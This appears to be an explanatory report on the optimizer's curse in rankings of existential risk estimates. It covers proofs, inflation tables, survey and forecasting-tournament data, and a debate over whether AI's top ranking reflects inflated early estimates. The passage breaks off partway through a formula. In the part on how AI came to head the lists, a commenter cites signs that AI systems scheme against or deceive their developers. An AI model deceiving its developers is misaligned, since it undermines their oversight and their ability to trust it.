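# Selection bias in ranking estimated existential risks

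## Why the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Researchers who study threats that could cause one, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and advanced AI, often estimate each threat's probability and rank the threats by it. These rankings help funders and governments decide where to put money and attention. But they are subject to the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect in which the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to exceed the true value of what it estimates, even when each estimate alone is unbiased.

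For example, an analyst might estimate the probability of threat A at 2% and threat B at 1.1%, when the true probabilities are 0.25% and 1%. The estimate for B is nearly right, but the estimate for A is eight times too high, and that error alone makes A look like the greater threat. If the analyst had instead underestimated A by the same factor, the estimate would have been about 0.03%, A would have ranked last, and few people would have quoted the number.

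A similar bias occurs, less visibly, when the ranking is correct. B would rank first with an estimate of 3%, but often not with an estimate of 0.3%. So even a threat that belongs in first place is more likely to rank there when its estimate is too high.

An existential risk estimate gives the probability that a particular cause will bring about an existential catastrophe within a given period, often a century. For a few threats, the estimate rests partly on data, such as the crater counts and telescope surveys that constrain how often large asteroids strike. For others, it rests almost entirely on argument and judgement. Nobody can check either kind of estimate the way they would check a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with a 10% forecast. Extinction would leave nobody to do the checking, and a catastrophe with survivors would supply only one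 case. A century without a catastrophe would also provide little evidence. If one expert puts a threat at 1% per century and another at 0.01%, they give a safe century probabilities of 99% and 99.99%, so a safe century favours the second expert by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1. A hundredfold error can therefore remain in a ranking for a long time without anyone finding it.

### The result and its proof

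Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who advise firms on which project to choose, but their set-up is general. An analyst estimates the true values μ₁, …, μₙ of n options as V₁, …, Vₙ and recommends the option with the highest estimate.

Nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event. Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the value an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job when the complete analysis would cost millions. They keep the word "true" despite mentioning the objection that such a value still depends on what the decision maker knows. The definition suits existential risk well because it requires only that a much better analysis would produce a different number from the one on the list, not that the world contains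 an objective chance of, say, a nuclear war that ends civilisation.

An estimate Vᵢ of a true value μᵢ is unbiased if its errors cancel on average, that is, if E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ, where E is the average over all the errors the analyst might have made. The estimate for an option picked beforehand, by name or by lot, therefore equals the true value on average. This can fail when the analyst picks after seeing the estimates, because the choice then depends on the errors.

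The proof relies on the convexity of the maximum. For several lists of numbers of the same length, the average of their maxima is never smaller than the maximum of their entry-by-entry average. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, so the average of their maxima is 1. Their entry-by-entry average is (½, ½), whose maximum is only ½ because averaging first lets the highs and lows cancel.

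1. Treat every possible set of estimates as one list. Since the estimates are unbiased, the average of all these lists is the list of true values.
2. By convexity, E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μₙ). The highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the truly best option.
3. The selected option cannot be truly better than the truly best one. Its own true value is therefore at or below max(μ₁, …, μₙ), and the average gap between its estimate and its true value is zero or more.

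The gap is strictly positive whenever the errors have some chance of lifting another option's estimate above that of the truly best one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reaches the same conclusion in two lines by comparing the winning estimate with the estimate of the truly best option. Neither argument assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, are equal or are independent.

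For two options, Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, write the larger of two numbers as their midpoint plus half the distance between them. If both estimates are unbiased, so is their midpoint, and all of the bias comes from the distance. When the two true values are equal, the true distance is zero, and an error in either direction makes the estimated distance too large because a distance cannot be negative. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then widen the distance about as often as they narrow it.

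### How large the inflation is

The simplest numerical case in Smith and Winkler's paper has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler call this 0.85 "expected disappointment". This report uses the term inflation for the amount or factor by which the estimate of the selected option exceeds that option's true value. If the estimates have an error spread of σ (the standard deviation of an estimate's error), the inflation averages 0.85σ, whatever true value the three options share.

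Ben-Haim sets out the short calculation behind this figure. Let F(v) be the probability that a single estimate falls below v, and f(v) its density. The highest of n independent estimates falls below v only if all of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. The density of the highest estimate is therefore n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹·f(v), and averaging v over this density gives the expected maximum. The factor n·F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ is below one for low values of v and above one for high values, so selection moves weight from the left of the bell curve to the right. For three options, the factor equals one at about the 58th percentile of a single estimate.

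Smith and Winkler calculated the values for up to ten options, and the value for a hundred comes from evaluating the same density numerically. The last column of the table applies the results to threats. Errors in small probabilities are more often multiplicative than additive, so the column uses a logarithmic scale, with the error spread σ measured in orders of magnitude. It assumes that σ is one order of magnitude and that every threat has the same true probability.

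| Options compared | Expected inflation, in units of σ | As a factor, if σ is one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | about 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | about 320 |

On these assumptions, the highest estimate for ten threats that each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000 would typically be about 3.5%. This inflation depends far more on the spread of the errors, σ, than on the number of threats. On a logarithmic scale, going from ten threats to a hundred adds about as much inflation as going from two to ten. Inflation on that scale is directly proportional to σ, so doubling σ squares the factor by which the highest estimate is too high. If σ rose from one order of magnitude to two, the factor for ten threats would rise from 35 to 35 times 35, or about 1,200.

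The factors in the last column of the table are averages on the logarithmic scale, so they measure the effect of selection alone. An error that is symmetrical in orders of magnitude is unbiased only on that scale. In an ordinary average, an estimate ten times too high adds more than an estimate ten times too low takes away. With σ at one order of magnitude, the ordinary average of the estimates is therefore about 14 times the true probability even before any selection.

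The column also describes an extreme. When all the true values are equal, the errors settle the whole ranking. Smith and Winkler went on to separate the three options, giving them true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ with σ still at one. The inflation figures that they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong, because of an error in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, replaced them. Ben-Haim's notes of 2019 still reproduce the old figures, so a reader may well meet them. These are some of the corrected ones:

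| Separation Δ, in units of σ | Expected inflation, in units of σ | Chance of selecting the truly best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the true values differ by one error spread, the correct figure is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original 2006 paper, so the curse shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested. It becomes small only when the true differences are two or three times the error spread. For threats whose estimates are uncertain by an order of magnitude, the true probabilities would have to be a hundred or a thousand times apart.

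Errors shared across estimates reduce this bias. Smith and Winkler show this with two options of equal true value whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher estimate exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so selection adds no bias. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time, and the average inflation is the full amount. An analyst who is too gloomy about civilisation's ability to recover from any disaster makes a shared error. It raises the estimate for every threat without changing which one ranks first, so the estimates may be badly wrong, but not because of selection.

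Selection also biases the other estimates in the ranking. By symmetry, the lowest estimate among three equal options is on average 0.85σ too low. Among ten equal options, the second-highest estimate is still about 1.0σ too high on average. A ranking of noisy estimates therefore makes the threats look more different than they are.

### From oil leases to decision trees

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the auction version of the problem in 1971. Thaler (1988) credits them with the first discussion of what economists now call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract of land, the oil under it is worth about the same to all of them, but each has its own estimate of how much there is. The highest bidder tends to be the company that has overestimated most. Even if the companies' estimates are right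 on average, their estimates for the tracts they win will be too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) put that hypothesis into a formal model and found that it held much more generally than the three engineers had claimed. Thaler suggests demonstrating the effect in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it.

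Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that he and his colleagues used the lognormal distribution for their analyses. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so in the early oil work they were already treating errors as multiplicative, which also suits small probabilities.

In an auction many bidders estimate the value of one prize, but the optimizer's curse can arise when a single analyst estimates the value of many options. Brown described this case in 1974 for a firm that estimates the value of possible projects and adopts those with high estimates. As Rasmusen (1992) summarises the point, the estimates for the adopted projects then look overoptimistic because the firm never adopts projects with low estimates. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", the difference between a decision's actual and predicted results.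 Smith and Winkler acknowledge that both papers described the effect before it had a name.

Rogard, Gelman and Lu also described this bias, and Gelman (2026) says in *The optimizer’s curse* that they and Smith and Winkler worked independently. Their example was a plan to test two ways of teaching mathematics and then use, in each school district, whichever had done better there. Adding up the winning scores across districts overstates what the policy would achieve. The journal received their manuscript in October 2003, more than two years before Smith and Winkler's paper appeared. Gelman prefers Smith and Winkler's paper, which covers many options with different uncertainties, while his own covers many choices between two options. He reports that his paper had been cited three times in nearly twenty years.

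Two other selection effects are easy to confuse with this one, but both can distort a single estimate without any ranking. Publication bias arises when authors and journals publish striking results and hold back dull ones. Observer selection arises because people can look back only on a history without extinction, which may make the danger seem smaller than it was.

### Overestimation and regret

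A ranking can name the wrong threat as the greatest, or give the wrong probability for the threat it names. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper on choosing between versions of a product after an experiment, separates the possible errors into three quantities. In the example from the opening, the analyst selected threat A, with an estimate of 2%, but its true probability was 0.25%. The greatest threat was B, with a true probability of 1%.

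- The overestimation of the selected option is its estimate minus its own true value: 2% − 0.25% = 1.75 percentage points. This is the inflation.
- The overestimation relative to the truly best option is the same estimate minus the highest true value on the list: 2% − 1% = 1 point.
- Regret is the true value lost by selecting an option other than the truly best one: 1% − 0.25% = 0.75 points.

"Best" here means highest in true probability, since that is what the analyst was looking for. The first quantity always equals the second plus the third, in every single case as well as on average: 1.75 = 1 + 0.75. In factors the relation becomes a product. The selected estimate is 8 times its own true value and 2 times the highest true value, and the analyst picked a threat 4 times less likely than the greatest one. (Ben-Haim uses the word "regret" for the first quantity, so the term needs checking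 from one text to the next.)

The identity also helps explain the mistake in Smith and Winkler's paper. At a separation of 2.0, the analyst picks wrongly 8% of the time, nearly always taking the middle option and losing 2, so the average regret is about 0.16. Subtracting that from the corrected inflation of 0.21 leaves an overestimation of 0.05 relative to the truly best option, which is the figure the 2006 paper printed. The same arithmetic gives the paper's 0.22 at a separation of 1.0. The old column looks very much like overestimation relative to the truly best option, mislabeled as overestimation relative to the chosen one. The mistake matters because comparing the highest estimate with the greatest actual risk makes the overestimation look smaller than comparing it with the actual size of the risk being estimated.

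Regret depends only on which option the analyst picks. It would have been 0.75 points whether the estimate for A had been 2% or 20%. A ranking can therefore be the best available even when its top estimate is much too high. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and nothing else is known to distinguish the options, a higher estimate still means a higher expected true value, and any reasonable correction lowers the high estimates by a common rule that preserves their order. Gelman, discussing the word "curse", similarly argues that the decision may be sound and that the mistake is to treat the winning estimate as a forecast of the decision's results. After simulating a range of experiments, Berman and colleagues recommend using uncorrected estimates to choose between treatments, but correcting the estimate of the winner's value unless the differences are large.

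*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a small simulation of 30 imaginary charities. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overstatement of roughly a quarter. The top-ranked charity was still the best one in a narrow majority of runs, and in most of the others it was among the best three. A donor could do no better than to follow the ranking, while expecting the chosen charity to save fewer lives than estimated.

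That reassurance depends on the errors being of similar size. In a second simulation, titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the charities, whose true effects were no better on average than the others'. One of these speculative charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. A donor who ignored the speculative charities and chose the one with the highest estimate among the rest saved nearly twice as many lives. When errors are unequal, the options the analyst knows least about fill the top of the list, so the ranking is wrong as well as the estimates. Threats to humanity are closer to this second case. Asteroid counts constrain estimates of impact risk fairly tightly, but no comparable data exist for a technology that has not yet been built.

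## Finding out where selection took place

The inflation of a top estimate depends partly on how many threats were compared, so anyone checking a ranking must first reconstruct the list from which the top threat came. That list is usually longer than the published one, and its contents depend on how the analyst defined and grouped the threats. Sometimes a whole field or its audience did the selecting, and the analyst saw none of it.

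### Counting the candidates

Grey goo, an accident in which microscopic self-replicating machines escape and consume the biosphere, is the usual example of a candidate missing from the published list. An analyst might make a rough calculation, get a tiny probability and leave it out. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) argues that grey goo still counts as a candidate, because a different error in the same calculation would have put it on the list. The estimate for the top-ranked threat had to be higher than the one for grey goo, just as it had to be higher than the one for nuclear war.

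If an analyst publishes ten threats after dismissing ninety, and all hundred have the same true probability, the highest estimate will be too high by an expected 2.51σ. Someone who counted only the published ten would calculate 1.54σ. With an error spread of one order of magnitude, they would understate the inflation by a factor of about nine.

But dismissed threats are usually less likely than published ones, and when they are, they may hardly matter. Suppose the ten published threats each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the ninety others 1 in 100,000. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 3.5%, so a dismissed threat could exceed it only if its estimate were 3,500 times too high. If σ is one order of magnitude, the chance that at least one of the ninety estimates is that far off is about 2%. If σ is two orders of magnitude for the ninety, the chance is about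 97%. A dismissed threat therefore matters to the extent that an error could have made its estimate the highest. Such an error may well be possible for grey goo, but probably not for a nearby supernova, because astronomers can estimate how often stars explode.

Few analysts publish what they dismissed, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in an early ranking, *Existential Risks* (2002). He listed ten named threats that could cause sudden extinction, roughly in order of probability, and added a catch-all for anything unforeseen. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen and grey goo. He also named nine ways humanity could lose its potential without sudden extinction, and ten hazards, including solar flares and supervolcanoes, that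 he had left out of the extinction list as too unlikely. Superintelligence appears twice among these nearly thirty candidates.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives estimates for about ten threats. titotal assumes a hundred candidate threats in his calculations but does not list them. Bostrom's paper documents fewer than a third as many, although it cannot show how many ideas he discarded before writing.

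A threat can also be missing from a ranking for reasons unrelated to its probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, it asked about extinction from pathogens in a separate survey because it feared spreading dangerous information. An engineered pandemic therefore could not have ranked first for extinction in the main tournament, whatever the forecasters believed.

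### How definitions change the contest

The same tournament shows how much the wording of the question affects which risk ranks first. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report these median forecasts from its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range questions. The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

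| Outcome | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |

Forecasters rank nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of mass death by 2100, but AI as the most likely cause of extinction by then. AI also ranks first for extinction by 2050, but not by 2030. These forecasts are consistent, because a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions alive, and the AI systems that worry forecasters most may not exist by 2030.

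None of the rows measures existential catastrophe. A world government that used superintelligence to hold power forever would be an existential catastrophe, but not extinction. Ord estimated the risk of this wider category over a century ending in 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Some critics object to Bostrom's threshold for existential catastrophe. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls it unnecessarily high because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering but from which humanity could recover.

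An analyst who defines the outcome and the date in advance can compare threats fairly under that definition. If the analyst instead looks at estimates under several definitions and reports the most striking one, every combination of threat and definition is a candidate for selection. With four threats and three definitions, an upward error in any of twelve estimates could determine which one is reported. The estimates will share some of their errors, so the effect is smaller than with twelve separate threats.

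### Splitting and merging threats

An AI system might help someone design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. An analyst could file that scenario under AI or under pandemics, or give it a line of its own. Suppose the estimates for four scenarios that cannot occur together are:

- 1.0% for AI without an engineered pathogen
- 0.8% for an engineered pandemic without AI assistance
- 0.5% for an AI-assisted pandemic
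- 1.2% for nuclear war

| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a line of its own | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | Nuclear war |
| Under AI | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | AI |
| Under pandemics | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | Pandemics |
| Under both | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | AI |

Any of the three threats can rank first without anyone changing an estimate. Counting the scenario under both AI and pathogens is reasonable if the analyst wants to know how much risk involves each. But the three totals then add up to 4.0%, while the overall risk is 3.5%.

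Published lists contain the same ambiguity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimates for extinction were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from nanotechnology weapons, and 0.5% from nanotechnology accidents. Combining the two nanotechnology categories would put nanotechnology first, though adding medians gives only a rough total. The survey also listed all wars at 4% and nuclear wars at 1%, although the first category includes the second. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who thought AI could cause a catastrophe named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the means. Another survey might have counted some of the risk in their AI estimates under those headings.

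Splitting a category can also change the estimates themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question lists the separate ways something could happen. In a survey with five detailed AI scenarios and one line for "pandemics", AI could therefore rank above pandemics solely because of the layout. The safest practice is to settle the categories before collecting estimates, then check whether the top-ranked risk stays first under other reasonable groupings.

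### Selection by analysts, communities and audiences

When one analyst ranks ten threats, the same person made all ten errors, and the analyst's notes may show which threats were considered. Selection by a research community is harder to see. Ten researchers might each study a single threat without ranking anything, and the field might then focus on the threat with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent, the expected inflation of that estimate is the same as if one analyst had assessed all ten threats.

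Selection also takes place when people join or leave a field. People who think a threat is large have more reason to join the field that studies it, and titotal suggests that those with low estimates may leave out of annoyance. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so its expert medians may partly reflect this selection.

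Audiences also select which threats they ask about. Journalists and podcast hosts often ask AI researchers for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI, but rarely ask anyone for the equivalent number for supervolcanoes. They can also choose which answers to report. If ten researchers give unbiased estimates of the same threat and a newspaper quotes only the highest, the quoted figure will on average be 1.54σ too high, even though each researcher considered only one threat. The 2008 survey may have a milder version of this problem, because Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of their medians and acknowledged that some blanks might have meant a probability of zero.

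The bias does not affect a researcher who estimates only one risk and chose it at random. The same is true if the researcher chose the risk because other people had ranked it first, as long as the new estimate does not repeat their errors. Even if an inflated estimate drew the researcher's attention to the risk, it does not affect what an independent investigation would find.

The objection weakens as the errors become more alike. Let ρ be the correlation between the error in the estimate that won the original ranking and the error in the new one. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and have the same spread, the new estimate inherits a share ρ of the original inflation:

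inflation of the new estimate = ρ × inflation of the original estimate

With ten equally likely threats and σ at one order of magnitude, the original estimate for the top-ranked threat is typically 35 times too high. Suppose a researcher makes a new estimate for that threat without ranking any threats. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the new estimate is typically about 6 times too high. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 24 times too high.

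Two of titotal's three replies to the objection concern this correlation. A researcher may anchor on an existing figure, or may share the mistaken belief that produced it. His third reply is that people who publish one number have usually formed rough opinions about many other threats, and so have an unwritten ranking. That would restore the full bias, but only if the researcher chose the threat because of those opinions. Someone who claims the exemption should be able to say how they came to study the threat and which earlier estimates they had seen.

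### How AI came to head the lists

titotal applies this reasoning to AI. In his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, rated a "nanowar" as the top threat in 1999 and became convinced in the early 2000s that AI was a greater one. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for a book that Bostrom co-edited, and founded the rationalist movement, an online community interested in reasoning and AI. The effective altruist movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, later grew up in close contact with the rationalists. Ord belonged to that movement and had worked alongside Bostrom. titotal's simulation typically overstates the top threat by a factor of tens of thousands, and he thinks it plausible that AI was the threat that early researchers happened to overestimate. Their error could then have spread among people who knew and read one another. He admits that a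 similar story is harder to tell about nuclear war.

A commenter on the post, Jack_S, calls this an extraordinary claim that needs far more evidence. He argues that several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone put numbers on it, and that most of those who later shared the concern were persuaded by the arguments. He names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Chinese academics, as people from separate intellectual lineages, but cites no historical documents. He says later evidence has strengthened the case, including the hacking abilities observed in AI systems and signs that some of them scheme against their developers.

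Historical records could help decide between these accounts. Later estimates that borrow from earlier ones would support titotal's account, and so would much lower estimates from people outside the circle. Warnings from before the circle existed would support Jack_S's account, as would similar estimates from people who had not read the circle's work.

The historical record supports Jack_S on the origin of the idea. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and the statistician I. J. Good raised the problem of controlling an "ultraintelligent" machine in 1965. Neither was ranking threats to humanity, but they also gave no probabilities, so their remarks are evidence that the worry has several sources, not that any particular probability estimate does.

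Neither account fits the early rankings neatly. AI was only fourth on Bostrom's extinction list in 2002 and tied with nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 survey, so an early error cannot simply have fixed it in first place from the start. Nanotechnology ranked first initially, but by 2022 it had no question of its own among the technological threats in the forecasting tournament. This would be expected if its estimate had been inflated, but it also shows that the field could demote a top-ranked risk. The setting may also have influenced Bostrom's ranking, which began, as he explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded to promote nanotechnology.

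The links between the lists support titotal's argument better. Bostrom (2009) cites Yudkowsky for the threat from superintelligence. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2008 survey (titotal confuses the institute with the Future of Life Institute). Stuart Armstrong, a fellow there, wrote the chapter on individual threats in Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), and Ord worked there too. Agreement among lists by researchers at one institute is weaker evidence than agreement among researchers without such ties, though the colleagues may all be right and may cite each other because the arguments are good.

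People further from that circle give AI much lower probabilities, though they often still rank it first for extinction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. The figures that Hadshar and the institute report show that the superforecasters agreed with Ord on the order of the threats but not on the ratios between them, although both write that the ratios agreed. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at about 5 times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project on existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptics 0.12%, but the institute had chosen the participants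 because they disagreed.

These gaps are what titotal's account predicts, but they would also appear if the experts understood AI better. The agreement on first place is not fully independent, because superforecasters in 2022 had almost certainly heard the argument about AI. Jack_S's best-known examples, Hinton and Bengio, may not have reached their views independently either. They gave their most prominent warnings in 2023, nine years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. Their expertise makes their judgement valuable, but showing that they reached it independently would require letters, drafts or interviews from before they met the argument.

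The later evidence that Jack_S mentions does not depend on who influenced whom. A system that can break into computers or deceive its developers is more dangerous than one that cannot, regardless of what first drew attention to AI. Such findings can justify raising an estimate, even one that began too high. They are much weaker evidence about whether the probability of an existential catastrophe is nearer 10% or 0.1%, and the borrowing between lists matters more for that number than for whether AI is dangerous at all.

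## Judging how large the errors in published estimates are

How much a top-ranked estimate is inflated depends mostly on the error spread σ, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities of existential risks are unknown. Analysts have to infer σ from how much forecasters disagree, how they reached their numbers and how well they predicted events that have since happened. Disagreement is the easiest of these to measure, but it can greatly understate or overstate σ.

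### The main estimates

Toby Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one philosopher's judgement. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new set of probabilities. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected estimates from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Other sources cover only AI. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, has asked about extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and published the answers in *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (2025). Two later surveys reused the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*,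 asked the audience of a Harvard lecture, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the original question.

| Respondents | Date | Outcome and horizon | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
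| XPT superforecasters, median | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| XPT experts on each threat, median | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Metaculus members | about 2023 | Extinction by 2100, possibly on a different definition | 1.9% | – | – |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues), median | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | – | – |
| Lecture audience (Kestin and Soares), median before the event | March 2026 | The same, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% | – | – |
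| Language models (Kauk), median | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | – | – |

The tournament's AI figures come from Hadshar, its pandemic figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, and its nuclear figures from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The expert median for pandemics is based on only seven people.

Only the last two rows are recent. The others record what people believed before 2025, and the tournament's participants made their final changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimates for AI range from 0.38% to 50%, a factor of more than 100, partly because the questions differ.

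### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants wrote down their own forecasts and reasons, then joined teams, discussed the questions and revised their numbers over four stages. Each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides, and the organisers awarded prizes for good explanations.

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. Forecasters with higher scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that fifth contained only five people.

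These results are weak evidence that the low figures are right. As Hadshar points out, the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they were a fairly small group who may have known one another's views. Scoring people on how well they predict a group's answers also cannot reveal an error that the whole group shares.

Karger and colleagues report that the two sides barely persuaded each other, even with incentives to share their best arguments. The conditions for persuasion were not ideal, since about half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and some participants later said they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met. But participants had four months to reconsider, far longer than most surveys allow.

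The gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction from engineered pathogens widened. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed both groups before and after the tournament, and the superforecasters' median estimate fell by about a factor of ten while the experts' rose slightly. Only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts answered the second survey, so part of the change may reflect who dropped out.

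### How far apart the forecasters were

If two estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of k, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √k or more. The larger of the two errors is smallest when the true value lies midway between the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The tournament medians for extinction from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of 100, so at least one group was wrong by a factor of ten or more. The error could be larger than ten because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

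The next table shows where the groups disagreed. "Mass death" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The estimates for both outcomes cover the period up to 2100.

| Threat | Mass death: superforecasters, experts | Ratio | Extinction: superforecasters, experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13%, 12% | 6 | 0.38%, 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 4%, 8% | 2 | 0.074%, 0.55% | 7 |
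| Engineered pathogens | 0.8%, 3% | 4 | 0.01%, 1% | 100 |

For engineered pathogens, the groups disagreed much more about extinction than about mass death. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 80 such disasters would cause extinction, while the experts' medians imply 1 in 3. The same is true to a lesser extent of nuclear war, where *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* identifies the effects of nuclear winter as a major source of disagreement. For AI, the groups differed by a factor of six on mass death, which accounts for most of their disagreement about extinction.

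The experts' answers on biological weapons also look inconsistent. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters' median, yet their median for extinction was a hundred times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a disaster could happen. It also suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The questions had different end dates, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other, but they give a reason to assign the 1% figure a large error.

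Group medians hide most of the disagreement between individuals. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed the individual extinction forecasts of the tournament's experts and superforecasters together. He converted each forecast to an annual risk and left out those of exactly zero. The table below converts his results back to total risks by 2100. The last row gives the implied spread as a standard deviation, calculated by dividing the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile, in orders of magnitude, by 3.29. This assumes the forecasts follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, where those percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart.

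| | AI | Nuclear war | Natural hazards other than pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% | 0.0007% | 0.000015% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.005% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Implied spread, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The bell curve fits the AI forecasts badly. The 95th percentile is 37 times the median, but the 5th percentile is about one ten-thousandth of it. Forecasters cannot give probabilities above 100%, but sceptical ones can give arbitrarily small ones. Seven of the 163 people gave a forecast of exactly zero for AI, and leaving those forecasts out makes the spread look smaller than it was.

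When forecasters disagree this much, the estimate also depends on how an analyst combines their forecasts. Grilo found that the ordinary average of the annual AI forecasts was 22 times their geometric mean, which is the average on a logarithmic scale. A ranking that uses ordinary averages for one threat and medians for another could therefore put them in the wrong order even if no forecaster made a mistake.

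### Why disagreement is not the same as error

An individual forecast can differ from the true value because of an error that all forecasters share, or because of an error particular to that forecaster. It can also differ from other forecasts because the forecaster understood the question differently. Let the standard deviations of these three components be σ_shared, σ_own and σ_wording, all on the logarithmic scale. If the components are independent:

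- spread between forecasters = √(σ_own² + σ_wording²)
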